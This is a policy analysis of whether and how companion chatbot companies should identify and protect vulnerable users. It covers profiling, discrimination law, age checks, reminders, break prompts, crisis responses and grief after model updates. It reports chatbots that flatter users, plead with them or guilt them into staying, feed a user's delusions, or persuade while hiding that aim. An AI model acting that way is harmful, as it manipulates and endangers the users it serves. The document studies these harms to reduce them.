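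For the trait that correlated at 0.3 with risk, this range is much narrower. There are about 7 lower-risk people for every high-risk person among flagged users, and about 23 among unflagged users. The score should therefore change the company's decision only if the benefit to each high-risk person is between 7 and 23 times the burden on each lower-risk person.

The offer can also do more harm than it seems to. Sehgal and colleagues warn that people may learn to dismiss prompts that appear too often, so false alarms could make the offer less useful to those who need it. A user who works out why she received the message may feel that the company has judged her unstable, and stop confiding in a chatbot that was doing her good. The company must also assess the psychology of all one million users to find the 100,900 who will get the offer, which is a drawback whether or not the law allows it.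 A link to support in the menu would not require this assessment.

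## When does protecting vulnerable users become discriminatory profiling?

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the less strict of the two statistical models included sexual orientation as a predictor of how humanlike people found Replika, but the link may well be due to chance because the sample was small.

Suppose a company built a risk score from that model anyway. The score would predict how humanlike people find Replika, which isn't a harm. To use it, the company would have to ask all its users about their sexual orientation or guess it from their chats. The company would then protect two people with the same habits differently because one is a lesbian. Deleting the question might not help, since software trained on chat logs can infer sexual orientation from a mention of a girlfriend.

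This is profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A better score would avoid some of these faults, but even accurate and well-meant profiling can wrong people.

### What a flag can cost

Nadia, another invented user, has bipolar disorder and has been well for six years. She practises Portuguese with a companion chatbot late at night.

If a company switches off a chatbot's voice for a user because it knows her diagnosis, it treats her worse because of a disability, which is direct discrimination. A company that knows nothing about users' health might instead restrict everyone who often chats after midnight. This is indirect discrimination if the rule disadvantages people with mood disorders or chronic pain much more than others and the company can't justify it. A rule with unequal effects can still be justified if it prevents serious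 harm and no gentler rule would do.

The company could also harm Nadia without restricting her use. A banner about mood disorders on a tablet she shares with colleagues could reveal her diagnosis. A note in her file that she is "high risk" could lead support staff to dismiss her complaint about a bill. If the company does restrict her use by shortening her sessions for her own good, it overrides an adult who probably knows more about her illness than the company does.

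A vulnerability score is also useful for sales, because it identifies people who will find it hard to leave. In a similar case in 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million after alleging that it had shared users' health information with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising, despite promising to keep it private.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A secret score is less likely to embarrass Nadia, but she can't challenge it. A more accurate score flags fewer people by mistake, but it reveals more about those it flags and makes them easier to exploit.

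A company can also wrong vulnerable users by doing nothing. Suppose Nadia tells the chatbot that she has had two manic episodes, hasn't slept for three nights and has found a message meant for her in car number plates. The company fails her if it ignores this in order to treat her like everyone else. The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*, cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed the paranoid delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself. He reportedly had a long history of alcohol abuse, self-harm and mental health problems, and Dong and Wang fault ChatGPT for failing to recognise the danger he was in.

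### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, counts scoring a user for attachment anxiety as profiling, even if nobody acts on the score. Article 9 forbids companies from processing data about health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. For a chatbot company, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal such facts indirectly. The case concerned Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, which could reveal an official's sexual orientation by naming a partner. By the same reasoning, an estimate of someone's risk of psychosis is probably health data, even if software inferred it from chats about number plates. Attachment anxiety is harder to classify because it is a personality trait, not an illness.

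Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the user explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the user contest the decision and have a human review it. If the decision uses health data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Showing someone a helpline number is unlikely to count as a significant effect, but closing the account of a person who relies on a companion chatbot might.

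Under the GDPR, a company that collects data for safety also can't use the data for an incompatible purpose, and users can stop it from profiling them for direct marketing at any time.

The EU's AI Act deals with exploitation more directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, intentionally or not, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

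Offering help to people with a disability isn't exploitation, so the ban doesn't stop a company from protecting them. The ban probably doesn't cover attachment anxiety or grief after a break-up, though severe, lasting mental illness can count as a disability. A companion app that used guilt to keep grieving users talking might still break a separate ban on manipulative techniques, which protects everyone but also requires significant harm.

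Article 5 also bans some social scoring. A company may not rate people over time by their behaviour or predicted personality and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting. Selling a chatbot user's dependence score to an insurer could fall under this ban.

The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It therefore excludes software that infers sadness from typed words, although Dong and Wang describe European law as strict about emotion recognition. New York's definition of emotional recognition algorithms, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, includes text.

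### American discrimination law

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids disability discrimination by businesses open to the public, but courts disagree about whether the law covers businesses that exist only online. In 2012 a federal court in Massachusetts allowed deaf people to sue Netflix under the ADA over missing captions. In 2015 a federal appeals court in California rejected a similar claim because Netflix's service was not connected to a physical place. A chatbot company's duties may therefore depend on where a user sues.

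Where the ADA applies, a business may not use eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are necessary. It may impose safety requirements, but federal rules require these to be based on actual risks, not "mere speculation, stereotypes, or generalizations". A company would struggle to meet that standard if it restricted people using a score that is wrong about 99 of every 100 people it flags.

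The ADA also requires businesses to make reasonable changes for disabled customers who need them, and it lets those customers decline special treatment. A business could therefore discriminate against Nadia by refusing her request that the chatbot avoid talk of secret missions, or by imposing that change on her because of her diagnosis.

Neither the ADA nor the federal civil rights law on businesses open to the public covers sexual orientation, but some state laws do. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate by sexual orientation, disability and several other characteristics, and in 2019 the state's highest court let a would-be customer of an online payments company sue under it. Except in claims that rest on the ADA, a person suing under Unruh generally has to show intentional discrimination. So the law would probably apply more easily to a score that openly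 used sexual orientation than to one that had the same effect through a proxy.

### Laws that require companies to notice

Newer laws require chatbot companies to look for some signs of danger, but the laws differ in which signs a company must notice and what it must do next.

| Law | What the company must notice | What it must then do | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, AI companions | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to crisis services | 5 November 2025 |
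| California, SB 243 | The same | The same | 1 January 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures | Safety risks, extreme emotions, signs of over-dependence, minors | Calm, remind or help the user, call a contact, or switch to a mode for minors | 15 July 2026 |
| New York, minors | Whether the user is an adult | Withhold 12 kinds of feature unless the user is | 1 January 2027 |

The two American laws on companion chatbots require companies to respond to what a user says. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. *Companion chatbots* (SB 243; California Legislature, 2025) requires a similar protocol. Neither law requires a company to estimate how dependent a user is or what kind of person they are.

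SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. A company might respond by giving users a psychological questionnaire. However, the annual reports that companies must file from July 2027 contain only protocols and the number of referrals, and must leave out personal information about users. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

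Article 11 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft (2025) would have required providers to assess every user's emotions and dependence on the product, while protecting their privacy. The final Interim Measures, which the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated into Japanese, drop that wording. Article 13 now requires providers to promptly identify safety risks to users. Under Article 18, a provider that finds signs of over-dependence must remind the user, for example with a pop-up, that AI is producing the replies.

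The change matters less than it seems, because Article 10 still requires providers to be able to warn about over-dependence, and they can't find signs of it without monitoring conversations in some way. A provider could respond only to plain statements, such as "I can't stop talking to you", or score every user in the background. The Measures don't specify which, though the first is much less intrusive.

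The consequences also vary in severity. A pop-up is mild, but if a user clearly threatens suicide or is suffering a major financial loss, Article 13 requires the provider to step in and promptly tell the user's guardian or emergency contact. The company may end up calling the wife of a man who told his companion chatbot that he had gambled away his savings, or the parents of a gay teenager who is suicidal because of their hostility.

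The draft would also have required a human to take over the conversation when a user brought up suicide. The scholar Jeremy Daum, cited by Singer and Sheehan (2026) in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, worried that a stranger suddenly appearing in a seemingly private conversation could make things worse. The final text replaces the takeover with "necessary measures" such as offering help.

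The Measures cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools. They also provide some data protection. Providers need consent or a legal basis to share conversations with third parties, and separate consent or a legal basis to train models on sensitive personal information. Enforcement may be weak, because the largest fine is about US$30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), though the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

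### Guessing who is a child

Age estimation is the most developed way of sorting chatbot users for their protection. Some systems estimate age from a selfie, using software trained on faces of known age. Others infer it from behaviour. When OpenAI introduced age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026, its signals included how old the account was, the times of day the person was active and the age they had given. Adults the system wrongly treated as minors could restore full access by verifying their age, for instance with a selfie.

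In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported tests of six programs that estimate age from faces. On a set of visa photographs, the average error had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 a decade earlier. The programs almost always made larger errors on women's faces than on men's.

An average error of 3.1 years is large when the legal age limit is 18. If errors follow a bell curve that is equally wide at every age, the software will classify about 30 per cent of 16-year-olds as adults and about 30 per cent of 20-year-olds as minors. A company can protect more children by requiring further proof of age from anyone the software estimates to be under 25. Only about 1 per cent of 16-year-olds would then pass without it, but about 90 per cent of 20-year-olds and 10 per cent of 30-year-olds would have to prove their age.

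Software that estimates age from behaviour might also classify an adult with an intellectual disability as a child because they write simply and ask about cartoons. A system for protecting children would then restrict a disabled adult.

Age is a much easier case than attachment anxiety because minors are a sizeable share of users on many services. Suppose 10 per cent of a million users are minors, and software flags 90 per cent of them along with 5 per cent of adults. Two-thirds of the people it flags will be minors. If equally good software screened for a problem that affects 0.15 per cent of users, fewer than 3 per cent of the people it flagged would have it.

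Age is also a fact that most people can prove. An adult who looks 16 can show a passport, but there is no equivalent document for secure attachment. Being labeled a minor is also less likely to stigmatize, since everyone starts out as one and the status is temporary.

New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies its restrictions by default until the company has determined that the user is not a minor. A user's own declaration of adulthood is not enough alone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Most laws on companion chatbots protect minors only when the company knows or has reason to believe that a user is one, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild.

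The restricted features include flattery, claims to have human emotions, and suggestions of a personal relationship with the user. An adult who refuses an age check will therefore get a chatbot with these features restricted, but the company doesn't have to judge who is vulnerable. An April 2026 version of a California bill, described in the California Assembly's *AB 2023* (2026), would similarly have let companies either verify ages or give everyone the specified protections.

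New York requires companies to offer more than one age check, including one that either doesn't use government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information they collect for a check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it, and may not use it for anything else. The law gives users no explicit right to appeal a wrong result, though a second method may serve as an appeal. China's Measures require providers to offer an appeal channel to users they treat as minors.

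Strict limits on data can also hinder protection. One of the features New York restricts is the use of a user's mental health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. This stops a companion chatbot from exploiting what a lonely 15-year-old confided last week. But the text makes no exception for safety, so it could also stop the chatbot from considering that the same child talked about suicide then. OpenAI's safety notes, which carry warning signs from one conversation to another, may conflict with this rule.

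### Testing users before they start

Dong and Wang make the fullest case for targeted protection. They object that China's Measures sort people only by age, and so treat a 30-year-old with a severe mental illness like any other adult. Under China's Civil Code, whether someone can make binding decisions depends on both age and mental condition.

One proposed check is modelled on finance, where firms must assess whether a risky product suits a customer before selling it. Before someone could use a customised romantic companion or highly immersive role play, the provider would assess their risk through questionnaires, age checks and signs in their behaviour. Low-risk users would get the ordinary service, others might get time limits or stronger warnings, and the provider could withhold immersive features from high-risk users who had nobody to look after them.

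The best argument for this is that a single rule for everyone would either be so strict that it spoils the product for millions of people or so loose that it may leave someone prone to mania in danger. To guard against abuse, Dong and Wang would ban using the results for commercial profiling or price discrimination, and would let users object, submit new medical evidence and get a human review. They say the results should not, in principle, exclude anyone from the service.

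Some details of their proposal undermine these limits. They describe a user's contact person as a source of advice, not a gatekeeper, yet their draft clause requires that person's consent before a provider offers emotional companionship to someone with a mental health problem. If a doctor's assessment and the provider's test disagree, they recommend whichever approach better controls risk. Nadia could bring a psychiatrist's letter saying she is well, and the provider could still deny her the feature because of her questionnaire answers. If she declined to share her medical records, the provider could test her instead, so she couldn't use the feature while keeping her health private.

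The comparison with finance also has limits. An investor can document her income and experience, but a companion provider would be judging a user's psychology with scores that so far identify individuals poorly. An investor whom a bank misjudges loses an investment, while a misjudged user could lose a relationship she values.

Disabled people have further grounds for suspicion, because others have often restricted their lives in the name of protection. The UN committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which China has ratified, rejects the idea that poor decision-making ability justifies taking away someone's legal right to decide, and recommends helping people make their own decisions. Making Nadia get a relative's permission to talk to a chatbot is hard to reconcile with that position.

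These objections are strongest against compulsory tests that restrict people, and much weaker against help a user has asked for or a response to something she has just said.

### Conditions for a defensible scheme

Asking for consent would avoid most of the paternalism, but people who refuse should keep the ordinary service so that the choice is real. Immediate danger is different, because a chatbot can respond to a suicidal message with a helpline number based on the user's own words, without a stored vulnerability score. Children can't always consent for themselves, which is one reason to set protections for them by law.

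The company should use the information only for safety and delete it when it is no longer needed. The people and software that choose advertisements, prices or messages urging users to stay should not have access to it. New York's rule for age data is a good model. A promise in a privacy policy isn't enough, since the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that BetterHelp shared users' health data for advertising after promising to keep it private.

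Before using a score, the company should test how often it is wrong in different groups, such as men and women or people with and without a disability. This takes far more data than the Replika trial had. The company needs about 680 people without the problem in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a score wrongly flags 15 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another. It also needs to know who belongs to which group, so it should use paid volunteers who agree to share that information instead of guessing its customers' sexual orientation.

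Even a well-tested score can't be equally fair in every sense. The invented questionnaire described earlier was right about 27 per cent of the people it flagged when 5 per cent of users had the problem. In a group where only 1 per cent had it, the questionnaire would be right about 7 per cent of those it flagged. A flagged person in that group would be much less likely to have the problem, although the error rates are identical. The company has to decide whether equal error rates or equally reliable flags matter more, and explain its choice.

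The tests also go out of date, since a score tested on last year's chatbot may not work on this year's. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) recommend repeated audits and point out that companies keep changing their models, memory features and rules.

The consequences of being flagged should be acceptable for people flagged by mistake, who will usually be the majority of those flagged. A suggestion the user can dismiss is often acceptable, but closing an account is not. Calling a relative requires much stronger evidence than a score, such as a clear statement of intent to die. The user should also have chosen the contact and known in advance under what circumstances the company would call.

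People need a way to appeal how the company has classified them, so the company has to tell them that it has done so. A user can prove her age to correct a wrong estimate, but she has no comparable way to disprove a score for attachment anxiety, and a human reviewer reading the same chats may be no more accurate than the software. For traits like this, the only reliable remedy is a setting that lets the user turn off the special treatment.

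A scheme that meets all these conditions would be more like a service than a screening programme. While she is well, Nadia could tell the chatbot that she has bipolar disorder and ask it to suggest calling her sister if she mentions sleepless nights and secret messages. She could also choose a one-day delay before she can cancel the arrangement, because she might want to cancel it as she becomes manic. The company would not need to predict anything about her personality. But this would miss people who don't know they are at risk, including many who are about to have their first episode.

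## Which safeguards work without sorting users by trait?

A company can try to protect people who don't know they are at risk without estimating anyone's personality. It can change the product for everyone, offer controls that users set themselves, or respond to what someone has just said. Researchers have tested few of these measures on real users. Li and colleagues reviewed 58 sources on humanlike chatbots and describe their list of safety measures as a proposal, not a validated standard.

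### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Few users seem to have forgotten that companion chatbots are not human, but New York and California require the chatbots to remind them regularly, on the theory that people who remember this will become less attached.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted briefly with a bot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same label and also read the bot's instructions, which were to persuade them and hide that aim.

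Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, by 13.1 with the label, and by only 6.3 among people who had read the instructions. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the bot. Of those who saw the label, 98 per cent remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information, because at least 98 per cent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI.

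The experiment measured persuasion during a few minutes of political argument, which is very different from attachment to a companion over a year. Still, it suggests that reminders would work better if they included something users didn't already know. For example, a companion app with instructions to keep people talking could disclose them.

Warnings inside a conversation may raise people's awareness of problems more than they change behaviour. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension in which a second AI model checked each reply for problems such as overconfidence, flattery and claims to human feelings. The extension hid its flags in the first week and showed them in the second. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said they were more aware of possible harms. But participants questioned or checked 10.8 per cent of flagged replies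 when the flags were visible and 8.7 per cent when they were hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Users rated 80 per cent of the warnings about relying on health or legal advice as helpful, but only 42 per cent of those about humanlike claims. People who had deliberately sought a supportive conversation found such warnings less persuasive, though the warnings are mainly meant for them.

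Reminders might also do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots know they aren't talking to a person but become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment. An isolated person might feel more alone when reminded that their only source of support isn't human. A user might also decide to "join" the chatbot by dying, a wish that a young person who died by suicide expressed in their last message.

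These are arguments and individual cases, not measured effects. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends using more reminders, not fewer, and having them cover mental health risks and signs of dependence. Researchers could test both views by randomly assigning companion users to get reminders at the start of a chat, during emotional moments or not at all.

The wording matters too. A chatbot can truthfully tell anyone that it isn't human, but if it adds that it feels nothing, it takes a side on a question experts haven't settled.

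### Changing how the chatbot talks

A chatbot's style has a much clearer effect on attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, to one of five versions of the same language model. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

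The researchers made the versions by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour, then adding or subtracting it in different amounts. This behaviour includes humour, apparent emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. The amounts ranged from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking). The table compares the versions above zero with those below it.

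| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believing that AI is conscious | +4.9 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
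| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of about 0.5 and was lower at 1, perhaps because people found the most eager version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3. Toning such a model down should reduce attachment, but toning down a very effusive companion chatbot a little might increase it.

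At the end of the month, participants could choose to say goodbye to the AI. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16 per cent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

Less attachment also didn't make people measurably healthier, at least within a month. The argument for a less relationship-seeking default depends more on a pattern Kirk and colleagues found in 23 per cent of participants, who enjoyed the conversations less over time but became sadder when they ended. The researchers call this a signal that dependency is forming, though it falls short of dependence. They estimate that one more person shows the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if they also discuss personal matters instead of politics.

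The treatment combined many features, so the trial can't show what would happen if a company removed only claims of feeling. It did test memory separately, by giving half of the participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats. This mostly made no detectable difference to attachment. Limiting memory therefore looks like a weak safeguard against dependence, though it may protect privacy.

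The evidence for reducing flattery is stronger. Besides the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Flattering AI gave users emotional support straight away, but over time made dealing with other people feel less rewarding and like more work. Users tend to prefer flattering chatbots, so a company that relies on their ratings may end up making its chatbot more flattering.

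Companies could also stop companions from pleading with users. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that often expressed needs, which made users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Others sometimes turned a conversation about the user's troubles to their own needs, and the user could end up comforting the app. The interviews can't show how much easier leaving would be without such messages. But a rule that a companion must accept a goodbye would barely affect ordinary users, and anyone who enjoys a clingy character could still ask for one in a story.

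### Break prompts and time limits

A large French experiment suggests that some people would be better off talking to chatbots less. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and lower in mood than the controls. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, adds that 12,365 people took part and that the chatbot group ate more meals alone and spent less time with family and friends.

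The much smaller Replika trial found no such effect on loneliness, but it could have missed a modest one. Still, making heavy users stop may not have the opposite effect of asking people to talk more. Someone who reaches a time limit might call a friend, but they might also open another app or lie awake.

A break prompt is a message that suggests a pause after a certain time. Users can easily dismiss it, so it does little harm but may not help much. No published trial seems to have measured whether such prompts shorten chatbot sessions or reduce dependence.

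The closest evidence comes from writing tasks with added obstacles. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short texts with a chatbot that was awkward to use in one of six ways. In one version, users could read replies for only 15 seconds at a time. In another, they had to hold down four keys to see the replies. All six versions made the work slower and more demanding, but participants also felt more strongly that the writing was their own. Chen and Gero had rejected longer lockouts because they might feel punitive in a quick exchange, but thought such delays might suit products meant to discourage use.

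A fixed session limit is harsher than a prompt and could hurt the heaviest users most. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to a companion on ChatGPT and is working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. A three-hour limit would cut those 15 hours by four-fifths at once. It might also interrupt a conversation about suicide.

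She could instead set her own limit and lower it gradually. But a person with impaired control can also raise it again. A one-day delay before any increase takes effect, like the one Nadia chose, would at least stop her from raising it on impulse.

### Responding to distress

When a user writes about suicide, a chatbot can show a helpline number, switch to a more careful model or message someone the user has named. In the earlier hypothetical example, software that reacted to direct statements flagged about 1,000 people by mistake. Showing them a helpline number would only add a line they don't need, but calling a relative of each would frighten about 1,000 families.

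The available figures on better responses come from companies. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It also reported that its changes as a whole had led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of standards it had set itself. That figure doesn't separate the effect of switching models from that of the other changes. Both it and the results of OpenAI's later simulated tests describe what the chatbot wrote, not what happened to users.

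Switching models can also hurt users if they notice the change. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Replika stopped taking part in erotic role play in 2023, it answered such messages with "let's change the subject". Users described sexual rejection and heartbreak. Someone who admits to wanting to die might feel similarly rejected if the reply is suddenly formal. A safer model should therefore probably keep the companion's name and tone while changing what it will say.

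Data & Society recommends "downshifts", in which the chatbot becomes less intense when a user shows signs of despair or psychosis, followed by a clear handover to human help. It also recommends testing these downshifts, which matters because withdrawing warmth from someone in despair could backfire.

A message to a contact the user has named can bring help that a chatbot can't give, but only if the user trusts that person. Someone chosen two years ago may now be an ex-husband the user is afraid of, so the company should ask users from time to time whether they want to keep the same contact. It should also publish how often such messages turn out to be mistaken, because users need to know this to judge whether to sign up.

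### When a safeguard causes grief

People already attached to a chatbot may experience a change to it as a loss. Replika removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children, but the change also affected adults worldwide. In a survey of 101 Replika users by De Freitas and colleagues, people felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close to it than to a close family member. Another 120 users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite car, app or brand, but less than a pet. Both groups came from online communities of enthusiasts, so typical users may be less attached.

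After the update, negative posts on Replika forums rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later Harvard study in which De Freitas and others used 54,861 Reddit posts to compare this update with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts in the month before | 13% | 20% |
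| Negative posts in the month after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The researchers counted words such as "depressed" and "can't cope" but did not diagnose anyone. People who post on Reddit are also often heavy users. De Freitas suspects the reactions reflect both differences between people, such as having fewer friends offline, and how the apps work.

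GPT-5 was reportedly less flattering than GPT-4o, and it reinforced delusions much less in an audit by Kirgis and colleagues. A change that protects some users can therefore take away something others valued. Negative posts rose less for ChatGPT than for Replika, which may be partly because OpenAI announced its update in advance and Replika didn't. But Replika is also a more intimate product, so the comparison can't show that advance notice helped.

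Giving users a choice about model changes may matter as much as giving them notice. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a study of 1,482 posts from a campaign to bring back GPT-4o. About 27 per cent of the posts showed emotional attachment, but the study concluded that users protested mainly because OpenAI had forced the switch on them. OpenAI later said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into newer models, yet Semafor found users who were still mourning because the new models didn't talk the same way.

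Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, found that no platform had deliberately designed how relationships with chatbots end. A company could announce a change early, keep the old version running alongside the new one for a while, and let people save their conversations. Li and colleagues also suggest a public log of changes that affect safety.

Whether companies should let people go back to the old version is less clear. Replika allowed this within two months for users who had joined before February 2023, and De Freitas and colleagues expected such an offer to reduce the sense of loss. But *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of Poonsiriwong and colleagues' paper, notes that users who think a loss is reversible may get stuck trying to restore the old personality. A firm end date might be kinder than leaving them to hope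 the old version will return. If the old version encouraged delusions, a company has a good reason not to bring it back.

### Testing on the people most at risk

Trait research can improve all of these measures without anyone scoring customers. A company could recruit paid volunteers who are lonely, anxiously attached or prone to unusual beliefs, and test its products on them before release.

Tests that look only at the average effect can miss harm to a minority. Suppose a new default improves wellbeing by 1 point for 90 per cent of users but lowers it by 5 points for the loneliest 10 per cent. The average still rises by 0.4 points, so the company concludes the change is good for people. Liu and colleagues give a reason to check lonely users in particular, since earlier research suggests chatbots make some users more socially confident and may leave others more isolated.

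A trait score that is too weak for judging individuals can still be good enough for recruiting a test group. If a trait correlates at 0.3 with risk, the top-scoring tenth will on average be about half a standard deviation above the mean in risk. Some of them will be at no special risk, which makes the test a little less sensitive but doesn't cause anyone to lose a feature.

Suppose a less relationship-seeking default reduces dependence among lonely people by 0.3 standard deviations. The company would need about 350 lonely volunteers, half using each version, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. It would need about 1,400 people to have the same chance of detecting that the default helps lonely people by 0.3 standard deviations more than it helps others. The second question is more interesting to psychologists, but answering the first is often enough to decide what to release.

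*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that volunteers in such tests may become attached to a chatbot and grieve when the study ends. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness about the conversations ending rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Researchers should explain this risk beforehand and let people keep using the chatbot or taper off.

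Delusion-prone volunteers need more protection. The company could first run simulated conversations, as Kirgis and colleagues did, and drop any version that performs badly. It could then compare the new version with the one already on the market, so that no volunteer gets a chatbot more dangerous than the one they could use at home. A clinician should monitor the volunteers and be able to stop the test.

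Volunteers can also show how people misread an explanation. Elangovan and colleagues' extension displayed "No issues detected" when it found no problem in a reply. Some users took this to mean that the reply was accurate, though the extension had only failed to find certain kinds of fault. Similarly, an anxiously attached person might read "I'm an AI, and I can't be there for you in person" as a rejection. A company that tests several wordings with such people can show everybody the clearest and least hurtful one.

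### The many who are not at risk

Universal measures burden people who would have been fine without them. By Kirk and colleagues' estimate, a company that moved 23 people from a relationship-seeking chatbot to a relationship-avoiding one would spare one of them the worrying pattern. The other 22 would get no benefit and might enjoy the new chatbot less. This is the prevention paradox again. Such a measure may prevent more harm in total, but that doesn't compensate someone who liked the old version.

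The seriousness of the objection depends on how much a safeguard burdens users. In that trial, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, and never more helpful. Users would therefore lose a little by not having these versions, and less over time. Stopping chatbots from pleading with users to stay burdens ordinary users even less. Obstacles like those Chen and Gero tested burden them more, because they slow down every exchange, even for someone who only wants to convert a recipe.

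Elangovan and colleagues' extension flagged 44 per cent of replies, yet 37 of the 45 users found the warnings at most slightly disruptive. Seven thought there were too many warnings and five thought there were too few, which is a good reason to let people adjust how often they appear.

Adjustable defaults answer much of the objection, but not all of it. Talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot made people want more AI companionship, so the users who turn the warmth back up may include the people the default was meant to protect. A company can accept that risk with warmth, which many people enjoy safely. It has much less reason to offer a setting that makes the chatbot endorse delusions or beg people not to leave.
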